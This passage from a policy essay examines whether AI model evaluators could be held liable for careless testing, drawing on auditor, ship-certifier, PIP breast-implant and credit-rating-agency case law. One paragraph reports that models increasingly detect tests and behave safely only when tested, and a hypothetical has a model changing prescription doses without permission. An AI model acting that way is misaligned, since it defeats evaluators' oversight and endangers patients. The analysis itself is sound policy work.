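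Evaluators of frontier models currently fail Kraakman's reliability condition, whoever pays them. A government institute could meet it if the law let it block releases. A non-profit or a paid auditor could meet it if the law made approval compulsory and stopped developers from shopping around for a friendlier evaluator.

### The shield that California dropped

SB 813 originally gave developers a legal incentive to have their AI models and applications certified, but did not require them to do so. The early text, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify them. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. The victim could rebut this presumption by proving that the developer had been careless.

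Supporters of this approach see the shield as an incentive for certification where no law requires it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a similar arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that would protect developers who opted in from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The non-profit Fathom campaigned for the IVO model in California. Weil objects that the shield rewards lenient verifiers, because the developer chooses who certifies it and wants the certificate more than the scrutiny.

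An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model causes $100 million of harm, and that the victims would win 40% of the time against a developer without a certificate. The developer's expected liability is $800,000. If a certificate cuts the victims' chance of winning to 10%, expected liability falls to $200,000, so the certificate is worth $600,000. For a developer that doesn't know how its model will do, a strict verifier that certifies 70% of models is worth $420,000. A lenient one that certifies 95% is worth $570,000, so it can charge up to $150,000 more.

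Supporters answer that the state polices the verifiers. In the early bill, a designation lasted three years before renewal, and the attorney general would set minimum requirements and rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier with 20 clients a year could earn an extra $3 million by being lenient. If losing its designation would cost it $10 million, that threat deters it only if the state has at least a 30% chance each year of noticing the leniency. That chance would be hard to reach because certified models rarely cause disasters, so a lax verifier may look exactly like a good one for years.

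Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have developed the theory behind licensed verifiers. In their proposal, which they call a regulatory market, the government licenses private regulators and requires companies to buy their services. This closes one gap in SB 813, since companies can't opt out. But if companies can still choose among the licensed regulators, regulators are still rewarded for leniency. Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on California's November recommendations, and that group went further by suggesting that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers. Assignment answers Weil's objection better than licensing does, because evaluators can't gain clients by being lenient.

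Another recommendation would fund public computing through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. As long as audits are voluntary, this would discourage companies from buying them. It would also raise no money from METR's work, because developers don't pay METR a fee.

The enacted SB 813 has no liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The Mondaq summary describes the meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The provision doesn't limit the use of this evidence to the defence. If an audit identified the weakness that the criminal later exploited and the developer did nothing, the patients' lawyers would put the audit before the jury.

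The provision covers lawsuits over a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system, so it mainly concerns developers and the companies that use their models. It doesn't settle whether an auditor is liable for a mistaken report. The law also doesn't make anyone liable solely for failing to comply with a standard set under it, so an IVO that departed from one would not automatically be at fault.

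### Can an evaluator find the danger at reasonable cost?

A power to block releases is useful only if the evaluator can tell which releases to block. Langenbucher's comparison with auditing suggests this will be difficult. Auditors and their clients roughly agree on what makes an error "material" or a company a "going concern", whereas AI researchers, lawyers and officials still dispute what "fairness" and "explainability" mean, and programmers and lawyers often struggle to understand each other. The meaning of "low" risk is similarly unsettled in frontier evaluation. METR accepted that description for models that had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own warning threshold.

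The rules that AI gatekeepers apply are also new, vague and likely to change, and legislators have left many of the details to agencies and standards bodies. Langenbucher concludes that these gatekeepers have to make predictions, whereas auditors mostly check records. Their apparent error rate may be higher, because people will decide only afterwards what counted as a mistake. After an attack on a chain of hospitals, for example, it will seem obvious which test the evaluators should have run.

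She also finds that no single kind of organisation corresponds to the financial auditor. Some AI gatekeepers work like consultants, with no tradition of independence from the client. Others certify one product against a list of requirements, which is a much narrower job than confirming that a whole company's accounts fairly present its finances. One organisation, METR, tests models, reviews developers' risk reports and investigates accidents. A single standard of care for "AI evaluators" would cover kinds of work that have little in common.

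California considered writing standards that might have helped. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 813 in which a state commission would publish minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards reflecting the best emerging practice. The enacted law dropped the commission. It instead requires a state agency to draw on existing standards when it sets criteria for IVOs, and to convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

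Better standards would not solve the problem of models detecting that they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that this was becoming more common, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. It also weakens the case for liability by making tests less effective. The invented evaluator's thorough test was worth running because it halved a 2% risk. If the model behaves safely whenever it detects a test, the same test might cut the risk only to 1.9%. With $100 million at stake, the test would then be worth $100,000, half of what it costs, and an evaluator that skipped it would not be careless under the Hand formula. Liability can make evaluators use existing methods, but it can help produce new ones only by making the search for them more profitable.

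Evaluators' limited access also restricts what they can detect. Access is easiest to improve for a government institute, because a law could let it demand documents and run its own tests, and make it a crime for developers to lie to it. METR has unusual access at Anthropic, but that access is limited and depends on the company's permission. A paid auditor sees only what its contract allows. Making any of them liable for what a developer hid would punish them for something they couldn't discover.

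Liability is more likely to work for auditors who check records. An auditor can find out at modest cost whether a developer ran the tests that its published framework promised, whether it did so before release, and whether anyone overruled the results. A court can judge that work much as it judges an accountant's. Kraakman's condition about detection is therefore close to satisfied for compliance audits, the work that paid auditors are likely to do most, but far from satisfied for forecasts of what a criminal might do with a new model. Langenbucher takes this uncertainty as one reason to reject strict liability for AI gatekeepers and to rely on vetting them in advance. The hospital patients, though, needed an accurate forecast. If an auditor correctly confirms that a developer followed a weak framework, the auditor has made no mistake for which the patients could sue.

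## Could an injured stranger sue an AI evaluator?

The hospital patients can sue the evaluator for careless testing only if they first show that it owed them a duty of care. The developer can instead sue under its contract, which normally includes a promise to use reasonable skill, within whatever limits the contract sets. How judges treat strangers' claims depends largely on whether the claimant lost money or suffered a physical injury.

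### Strangers who lost money

In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and supplied 32 copies, knowing the company would show them to lenders. The balance sheet gave a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. A lender that had relied on the certificate sued. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a thoughtless slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let the lender pursue a fraud claim, because a jury may infer fraud from an audit so poor that the auditor can't have believed its own certificate.

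Cardozo had been more generous in *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), which let a buyer of beans sue public weighers who had overstated the weight. The seller had hired the weighers, but they knew who the buyer was, sent him a copy of their certificate and knew that he would pay by weight.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American case law, takes a position between these cases and a duty to everyone. Under section 552, professionals who carelessly supply false information for business use are liable to the people they mean to guide, or know that their client means to guide. The professionals don't need to know these people's names, but the loss must come from relying on the information in the kind of transaction the professionals had in mind.

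California's Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992), after investors in the bankrupt Osborne Computer sued its auditor. The court reasoned that the client controls its own accounts, so liability to every foreseeable investor could far exceed the auditor's share of the blame. Investors can also pay for their own investigation or bargain for guarantees. The court doubted that more liability would improve audits and thought it might make them scarcer.

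English law reached a similar result in *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics company, and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit of £1.3 million when the company had made a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty. For a duty to exist, the court required that the harm be foreseeable, that the parties' relationship be close enough, and that imposing the duty be fair, just and reasonable. Parliament required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company's managers, but Caparo had used it to make investment decisions.

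A few American states have gone further and allowed anyone who foreseeably relied on the accounts to sue. New Jersey's Supreme Court did so in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983), but the state legislature later narrowed the rule. The table shows how these rules would probably treat a bank that lends an AI developer $50 million because of a careless evaluation.

| Rule | Evaluator knew of no lender | Evaluator knew the developer wanted the report for this loan | Evaluator also dealt with the bank |
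|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No claim | No claim | Claim |
| Restatement and California | No claim | Claim | Claim |
| England | No claim | Claim | Claim |
| Foreseeable reliance | Claim | Claim | Claim |

The hospital chain's claim would fail under all of them, because it never relied on the report in any transaction. Suppose that $70 million of the $100 million loss is the chain's lost income and $30 million is the patients' injuries. Excluding the lost income makes no difference to an evaluator with $5 million, since the injuries alone come to six times what it has. It matters more to a rich evaluator, because the thorough test would then reduce its expected liability by $300,000 instead of $1 million. If the injuries came to only $15 million, the reduction would be $150,000, which is less than the test costs, and the firm would skip it.

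### Strangers who were hurt

The reasoning in *Bily* is much weaker when the claimant is a patient. Nobody in an emergency ward can commission a second evaluation of an AI model or bargain with its developer. The Restatement therefore has a different rule for physical harm, in section 324A. It covers anyone who undertakes a service for someone else, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. If they perform it carelessly, they are liable for the third person's injuries when at least one of these is true:

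- their carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- they had taken on a duty that their client owed to the third person;
- the harm happened because the client or the third person relied on the service.

The rule covers unpaid work, so METR's refusal of fees would not protect it. The hospital patients never saw the report, but the developer's reliance is enough to meet the reliance condition.

American courts have applied similar reasoning to product certifiers. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal and sued the magazine's publisher. A California appeal court rejected her strict liability claim but let her claim for negligent misrepresentation proceed, because the publisher had used its reputation to encourage people to buy the shoes and the seal implied that it had taken reasonable care to examine them. In *Hempstead v.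 General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court relied on section 324A when it refused to dismiss a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had tested and approved the design of an extinguisher that exploded. Neither court found that the certifier had been careless.

The closest precedents for the hospital patients may be two cases about blood transfusions. William Snyder caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984 and sued the American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for blood banks and inspected them. He had no dealings with the association, but it had opposed a screening test that might have kept infected blood out of the supply. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the association owed him a duty of care and upheld a verdict that made it 30% responsible for $1.35 million of damages. But in *N.N.V. v.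 American Association of Blood Banks* (1999), a California appeal court found that the association owed no duty to a child infected in the same period, partly because the science had been unsettled. An AI evaluator sued in California would cite *N.N.V.*, since scientists haven't settled how to test for dangerous capabilities either.

The patients could also rely on *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), a California Supreme Court decision. School officials had written glowing references for a colleague despite knowing of complaints about his sexual conduct with pupils. Another district hired him, and a student there said he assaulted her. She had never read the references, but the court held that her school's reliance on them was enough. The duty it recognized was limited mainly to misstatements that create a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury. The officials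 had allegedly concealed what they knew, whereas the evaluator missed a danger. However, the court drew on section 311 of the Restatement, which also covers people who fail to take reasonable care to check their information.

#### Ships and aircraft

Classification societies inspect ships and certify that they are fit to sail. Like AI evaluators, they work for the party they inspect, and many are non-profits. In 1986 the *Nicholas H*, carrying metals, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai first recommended permanent repairs, which would have required a dry dock. The shipowners objected, and he approved temporary repairs instead. The ship sank within days with cargo worth about $6 million. International rules capped the shipowners' liability, so the cargo owners settled with them for $500,000 and sued the society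 for the rest.

In *Marc Rich & Co. v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless and the harm foreseeable, but found by four to one that there was no duty of care. Lord Steyn thought a duty would upset the rules that shipowners and cargo owners had long used to divide such losses, and would add another layer of insurance. He also worried that classification societies, which work for everyone's safety at sea, might become defensive or refuse risky inspections. METR could make nearly the same argument about its own evaluations. It couldn't rely on the argument about dividing losses, because no international agreement divides AI losses between developers and patients.

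English courts have been more willing to find a duty of care to injured people than to cargo owners. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an inspector approved a home-built light aircraft whose propeller didn't match its gearbox, and a passenger was hurt when it crashed. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and the flying association he acted for owed the passenger a duty of care, and distinguished *Marc Rich* as a case about property and commercial risk. The hospital patients resemble the passenger much more than they resemble the cargo owners, though only a few people could have been aboard the aircraft.

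American courts have also protected classification societies, except from claimants the societies knew about. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai lost *Otto Candies v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai* (2003) because it knew that a particular buyer would rely on its certificate when purchasing a ship. Spain lost its suit against the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the oil tanker *Prestige* before it broke up off Spain in 2002 and polluted the coast. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Spain had too little evidence of recklessness, without deciding whether a society owes a coastal state any duty.

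### The breast implants

The fullest test of a certifier's liability to injured strangers comes from France. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, which it could not sell in the EU until a notified body had approved its quality system. It appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, which first approved the system in 1997. After the EU moved implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also certified their design in 2004. According to a judgment by the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, PIP had started using an unapproved gel in October 2002. French inspectors found out in March 2010, and PIP was in liquidation by the end of the month. The health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

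PIP could pay almost nothing, so the women turned to TÜV. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) puts worldwide sales at around one million implants between 2001 and 2010. TÜV had certified PIP's procedures but had never tested the implants themselves, and it argued that the law required nothing more.

#### The European ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. According to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*, German law made TÜV liable only if it had broken a contractual obligation or a rule intended to protect her. Germany's highest civil court therefore asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive on medical devices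 required.

The Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general obligation to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to do its job. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, emphasise that under the ruling a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but national courts decide whether patients can sue.

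#### Germany and France disagree

A German court rejected Schmitt's claim four months later. Langenbucher explains that the judges thought TÜV could rely on PIP's documents and had no duty to visit unannounced or check what the implants contained. In 2020 the same court held that patients can't sue a notified body under its contract with the manufacturer, but may have a tort claim depending on the facts. The ruling made little practical difference to the women. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, the last of which became final in 2023, as well as wins in Belgium, Italy and Spain.

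In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it in 2015, ruling that it had fulfilled its obligations as a certifier (Medical Xpress, 2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). The Paris judges found TÜV liable in 2021, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

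Other women had sued separately, and in February 2021 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld two more judgments against TÜV. The court accepted 13,456 claimants and rejected 6,205 whose papers didn't prove that they had the certified model, according to its press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021).

The French finding of fault rests on a comparison of PIP's gel purchases with its production. PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. It had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database, but it had not falsified its purchases of the approved one, and TÜV's auditors had inspected the purchasing department during their visits. The judges concluded that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. They also concluded that such a visit would have exposed the fraud,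 because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking the gel's supplier would also have exposed it.

TÜV replied that the comparison was much harder than it looked, because auditors would have had to separate this gel from PIP's many other raw materials, work out how many implants of this type PIP had made, and allow for stock left over from earlier years. It also argued that it had no reason to look, since the implants had ruptured at about the same rate as other makers' until late 2009. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in May 2023. TÜV's own auditors had told criminal investigators that checking raw material supplies was one of the first steps in an audit.

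TÜV Rheinland stresses in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. But an auditor can be deceived by a fraud that it should have caught, so a victim of fraud may also have been careless.

But the Cour de cassation quashed the rest of the Aix judgment and sent the case to an appeal court in Lyon. The Aix judges had blamed TÜV for letting PIP put the European safety mark on its implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and TÜV could have detected the anomaly only at its audit in November 2004. A woman who received her implants in 2003 might therefore have no claim against TÜV, even if it was careless in 2004.

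#### What the women received

In early 2023 an appeal court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to their lawyers (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). At that rate, the 13,456 claimants accepted in Aix would have received about €223 million in total. In another case, reported in January 2024, a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, according to Implant Register. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further 2024 rulings in which the Cour de cassation accepted that the certifier could be liable.

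In January 2026 the commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay between €6,000 and €47,000 each to 371 women, most of them British. The news agency EFE described these awards as final, and earlier French payments as advances made while doctors assessed the women. The women's lawyer expects more decisions over the next two years. By the time of the ruling, PIP's fraud had been public for almost 16 years, and TÜV had remained solvent and able to defend itself. The hypothetical evaluator, with $5 million, would probably have run out of money long before any patient received a final award.

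#### What EU lawmakers have done since

EU rules now require notified bodies to visit manufacturers of medical devices unannounced, so an auditor that makes no visits can no longer defend itself by saying it had no reason to be suspicious. Lawmakers have done less about compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, but Langenbucher notes that it doesn't treat certifiers as manufacturers. A patient can use its presumptions about defects and causation against the developer, but not against the certifier that approved the system. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in October 2025. That directive wouldn't have covered certifiers either, so claims against them depend on national law, on which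 Germany and France differed.

The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but it doesn't make clear whether the insurance must cover claims by third parties, such as injured strangers. Langenbucher thinks the insurance more likely protects the manufacturer that hired the notified body.

### A private report to the developer

Suppose the evaluator gives its report of "no dangerous capability" only to the developer. The patients didn't rely on the report, but they can argue that the developer did, which is enough under section 324A. The evaluator's best reply is that the developer never depended on the report, since frontier developers test their own models. Many American courts find that an inspector has taken on a client's duty only if its work replaces the client's own safety work instead of adding to it. Those rulings weaken the argument that the evaluator took over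 the developer's duty, but they leave open whether the developer relied on the report.

The patients must also prove that a correct report would have stopped or changed the release. This will probably depend on the developer's internal messages. If managers had agreed to delay the model unless the evaluator cleared it, the patients have a good case. If they had already announced the release date and hired the evaluator for reassurance, a better report might have changed nothing.

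Foreseeability is easier to show than it first appears. Under section 449 of the Restatement, a third person's crime does not excuse a defendant whose carelessness consisted of failing to guard against that kind of crime, though the evaluator will still blame the criminal. The developer had asked the evaluator to test whether the model could help an amateur break into computer networks, and an amateur then used it to do so. If the criminal had instead used the model to design a poison, the evaluator could say that nobody had asked it to test for that.

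However, foreseeable harm doesn't always create a duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to hold handgun manufacturers liable in negligence to people shot by criminals, partly because there were so many possible claimants and the manufacturers' connection to each shooting was so remote. Cardozo's worry about liability to an indeterminate class could apply to physical injuries too if a single model can harm millions of people. An evaluator is further from the criminal than a gun manufacturer is, although the purpose of its work was to detect this danger.

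### A published report

Publishing a report means more people might rely on it, especially the model's customers. Suppose the hospital chain reads in a report that a model almost never exceeds its instructions, so it lets the model manage prescriptions. The model then changes doses without permission and injures patients. Patients who never read the report didn't rely on it themselves, but they can point to the hospital's reliance, as the student in *Randi W.* could point to her school's. They may still have to show that the evaluator expected hospitals to use its findings this way, and the evaluator may have disclaimed any such use in the report.

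*Hanberry* fits an evaluator like METR less closely, because METR doesn't lend its name to a model to increase sales. An evaluator that licensed a "tested safe" badge for a developer's advertisements would be in much the same position as the magazine. If there is no badge, American courts may treat an evaluator's report more like a book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia sued its publisher, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the contents. An evaluator does its own testing and writes its own conclusions, so it couldn't rely on that ruling as easily as a publisher could.

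The date of a published report can also decide the case. A mistake in METR's pre-release summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could in principle have contributed to the release. A review published after release could at most have persuaded the developer to keep the model available or customers to adopt it, so the evaluator would be responsible only for harm that came after the review. The French judges needed the same kind of chronology to decide which implants TÜV could have kept off the market.

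### A statutory audit

When a law requires an audit, judges will look at whom the law was meant to protect. In *Caparo* it was meant to protect shareholders acting together, which excluded investors. In *Schmitt* it was meant to protect patients, though that did not guarantee them a claim. When someone has a public duty to provide information, the Restatement's rule on financial loss also widens to protect everyone the duty was meant to benefit. If a legislature requires tests for catastrophic risk, it would be hard to deny that it meant to protect the public.

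Causation is also clearest here if the law forbids release without approval. PIP needed TÜV's approval to sell its implants, so the women could argue that a refusal would have kept the implants off the market. Failing a voluntary audit under California's SB 813 would not keep a model off the market. If the state adopted its November recommendations, the patients would have to prove what officials would have done with a correct report, and the verifier could argue that the officials were responsible for deciding whether to shut a model down.

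Patients may face a further obstacle if the auditor exercises state power. When Germany's TÜV inspects cars, it acts with delegated public authority, so Langenbucher notes that claims go against the state. When it works as a notified body, it is a private contractor, and claims go against TÜV itself. The US government generally can't be sued over its officials' policy judgments, which would protect a federal institute that chose one reasonable test over another. It has less protection when officials skip a step that the law requires. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that a federal agency had licensed it without first receiving the required safety data, and the Supreme Court let the claim proceed. A law that lists the tests an AI institute must run before it clears a model would therefore give injured patients more grounds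 to sue than one that leaves the choice to the institute's experts.

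## What happened when credit rating agencies were exposed to expert liability?

TÜV Rheinland contested its liability in court for more than a decade. American credit rating agencies escaped it more quickly in 2010, when Congress tried to make them liable for careless ratings. They refused to let bond sellers name them in offering documents, and on the day the law took effect, the regulator let sellers leave the ratings out.

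A credit rating is a graded opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA down to D, and bonds rated BBB- or better count as "investment grade". Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s bond sellers have paid, which gives the agencies a reason to be generous.

Ratings are especially important for asset-backed securities. Ford Motor Credit, for example, lends money to car buyers. It can pool thousands of these loans and sell securities that pay investors from the buyers' repayments. Investors can't easily judge the loans themselves, so a sale often depends on the securities receiving a particular rating. When a sale does depend on a rating, rules called Regulation AB require the seller to disclose the rating in its prospectus and name the agency.

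### The exemption and its repeal

The Securities Act of 1933, passed two years after *Ultramares*, gave investors in public offerings the kind of claim that the lender in that case lacked. Accountants, engineers and other experts must consent in writing before a seller can name them as having prepared or certified part of its registration statement, the document it files with the SEC. Under section 11 of the Act, investors can sue an expert who has consented if that part is materially false, and the burden is on the expert to prove that it took reasonable care. This is known as expert liability.

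Rule 436(g), which the SEC adopted in 1982, exempted SEC-recognised rating agencies from expert liability by declaring that their ratings were not part of the registration statement for the purposes of section 11. Sellers could therefore print a Moody's rating in a prospectus without Moody's permission, and investors who relied on it had no section 11 claim against Moody's. Small agencies that the SEC did not recognise still had to consent and accept liability.

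The exemption lasted 28 years. After many highly rated securities based on American mortgages defaulted in 2007 and 2008, the SEC's *Concept Release on Possible Rescission of Rule 436(g)* (October 2009) asked for comments on ending the exemption. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2011), in *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB*, counted eleven published replies. Five came from employees or consultants of the four major agencies. All five opposed repeal, and some suggested that the agencies might refuse consent. Two lawyers advising Moody's argued that agencies might be unable to prepare ratings if they had to prove their own diligence in court. Large investors, including California's public pension fund, CalPERS, supported repeal.

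The Massachusetts office was sceptical of the agencies' warnings. It pointed out that other industries had previously predicted that section 11 would ruin them, and quoted a standard legal treatise according to which the section produced no substantial recovery for its first 30 years.

Congress acted before the SEC did. Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the financial crisis, nullified Rule 436(g) from 22 July 2010, the day after President Obama signed the Act. Moody's announced on 15 July that it would not consent to being named, followed by S&P on 16 July and DBRS, a smaller agency, on 20 July. Fitch also refused. Sellers of asset-backed securities had to disclose ratings but could not do so without the agencies' consent, so public offerings stopped on 22 July.

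That same day, SEC staff sent Ford Motor Credit a no-action letter, meaning they would not recommend enforcement against a particular practice. Ford had asked about its own offerings, but the letter allowed every issuer of asset-backed securities to leave the ratings out of the prospectus until 24 January 2011. In November 2010 the staff extended this relief "pending further notice" (*Regulation AB Item 1120*, 2010). The agencies were still refusing, and without the extension no issuer could have made a registered offering.

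The Massachusetts office objected that the SEC could have waited for the agencies to set a price for accepting liability, or recognised new agencies willing to accept it. The SEC could also have tried to create a formal exemption through rulemaking, though that would have been legally risky. A no-action letter does not change the law, so section 939G and the disclosure rule remained in force while the market relied on the letter.

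#### The relief that stayed

The SEC's 2010 relief stayed in place after the emergency ended. Americans for Financial Reform (2022), an advocacy group, and nine other signatories asked the SEC to withdraw it. In the *Petition for Policy Clarification on Credit Rating Agencies* (2023), drafted by the International Institute of Law and Finance, a group of researchers and policy advisers asked the SEC to confirm that section 11 applies to the agencies. In June 2023 an SEC commissioner wrote in a *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M* that the relief still "effectively shields" agencies from certain private lawsuits, and that the SEC could review whether it struck the right balance.

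The SEC then reopened its rules on asset-backed securities in a concept release in the Federal Register (2025). It asked for comments on data about individual mortgages and on the definition of an asset-backed security, but none of the release's headings concerned ratings or the agencies' liability. Congress repealed the agencies' exemption from expert liability in 2010, but it survives in practice because SEC staff do not enforce the disclosure rule that would make the agencies' consent necessary.

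### Ratings after the Act

Other parts of Dodd-Frank did increase the agencies' legal exposure. The agencies had often defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech, which left investors to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Under Section 933, investors at the start of a fraud case needed to show only that the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to impose penalties.

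Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, tested whether these changes improved ratings. They studied 26,625 rating announcements on the bonds of American non-financial companies between January 2006 and May 2012, including 8,019 after the Act. They counted a below-investment-grade rating as a false warning if the bond did not default within a year. They measured how much investors learned from a downgrade by how far prices fell around it.

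| Average, before adjusting for companies' condition | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | about BB+ | about BBB- |
| Share of ratings that were false warnings | 44.8% | 39.2% |
| Change in bond price around a downgrade | −1.02% | −0.65% |
| Change in share price around a downgrade | −2.46% | −1.25% |

Ratings look more generous and more accurate in the first two rows, which don't adjust for companies' higher profits and lower debt as they recovered from the recession. When Dimitrov and colleagues compared companies in similar condition, the odds of a rating below investment grade were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. For an average bond, the chance of a false warning rose by about 14 percentage points.

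They attribute this to one-sided penalties. Investors sue an agency that gives a good rating to a company that then defaults, but nobody sues over a poor rating for a company that survives. An agency can therefore protect itself by rating everyone a little lower, and investors learn to discount its downgrades. As expected, the effect was strongest where an agency had the most to lose. In industries where Moody's and S&P faced the least competition from Fitch, the odds of a false warning were about eight times as high after the Act.

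The study's measure of false warnings is weak because very few companies default within a year, so nearly every rating below investment grade counts as false, however sensible it was. No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, so the study could not show whether the Act reduced missed defaults, the error that Congress cared about. It also had no comparison group of agencies unaffected by the Act, and the agencies might have become stricter after the crisis anyway to repair their reputations. Dimitrov and colleagues reply that the effect grew stronger as the bill came closer to passing. They also found that ratings became stricter after the 2001 recession, but without the same pattern across industries.

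The study provides little evidence about expert liability itself, because the agencies had escaped it. It acknowledges that the agencies' refusal made section 939G less relevant to the results. It also covers only corporate bonds, and warns that the findings may not apply to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

Later work found more benefit from liability. *The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) reports that after the Act the agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before raising a rating, and that their upgrades were less likely to be reversed or followed by a default. The Act had little effect on decisions to downgrade. This is compatible with one-sided penalties, since upgrades are the decisions an agency might be sued over. Liability may have made agencies more careful about upgrades while making their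 downgrades less informative.

This caution may have harmed other companies. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar companies that had no rating. Duanmu and McBrayer (2024), in *Structural Drivers of Credit Rating Uncertainty*, found that agencies disagreed more often and by wider margins after the Act. This disagreement may reflect more independent judgment or noisier ratings, so it doesn't show whether rating quality rose or fell.

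### The lawsuits that succeeded

Agencies could still be sued for fraud even if they refused to be named as experts in a prospectus. The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 over its pre-crisis ratings of mortgage securities. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle that case and similar ones brought by states. It signed a statement of facts acknowledging that business concerns had affected its rating models, though it did not admit to breaking the law. Moody's settled with federal and state authorities in 2017.

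Governments brought these cases, which concerned deliberate deception. A government can pay for a long investigation and demand internal emails before it sues. Private investors recovered much less. Americans for Financial Reform wrote that the agencies largely escaped liability in investors' lawsuits, although banks and other financial institutions had paid an estimated $250 billion in litigation over the same kinds of securities.

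CalPERS was an exception. It put $1.3 billion into three top-rated investment funds that collapsed, then sued the agencies for negligent misrepresentation. In *CalPERS v. Moody's* (2014), a California appeal court allowed the claim to proceed under the rule from *Bily*, because the agencies had directed their ratings at a limited group of qualified investors. S&P later settled for $125 million and Moody's for $130 million.

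The clearest judgment against a rating agency for carelessness came from Australia. In 2006 S&P gave its AAA rating to notes designed by the bank ABN AMRO. The notes used borrowed money to make large bets on the creditworthiness of companies, and the bets increased after losses. A group of councils in New South Wales bought the notes through a financial services company and lost about A$16 million, most of what they had invested. The trial judge found that no reasonably competent agency could have given the notes that rating. S&P had accepted ABN AMRO's key assumption about how much prices would fluctuate without checking it properly.

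In *ABN AMRO Bank v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), the Full Federal Court upheld the finding that S&P owed the councils a duty of care, even though they had no contract with it. S&P knew that investors would rely on the rating and published it for that purpose. Cardozo's fear of indeterminate liability had less force because only people who bought these notes could claim, and they could lose no more than they had paid.

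An AI evaluator that copied a developer's untested figure into its report would have made a similar mistake. A bank that lent to the developer because of that report could cite *Bathurst*, but the hospital patients could not easily do so, because they never relied on it. S&P could pay $1.375 billion and stay in business, but that sum is 275 times everything the hypothetical evaluator owns.

### Why the refusal worked

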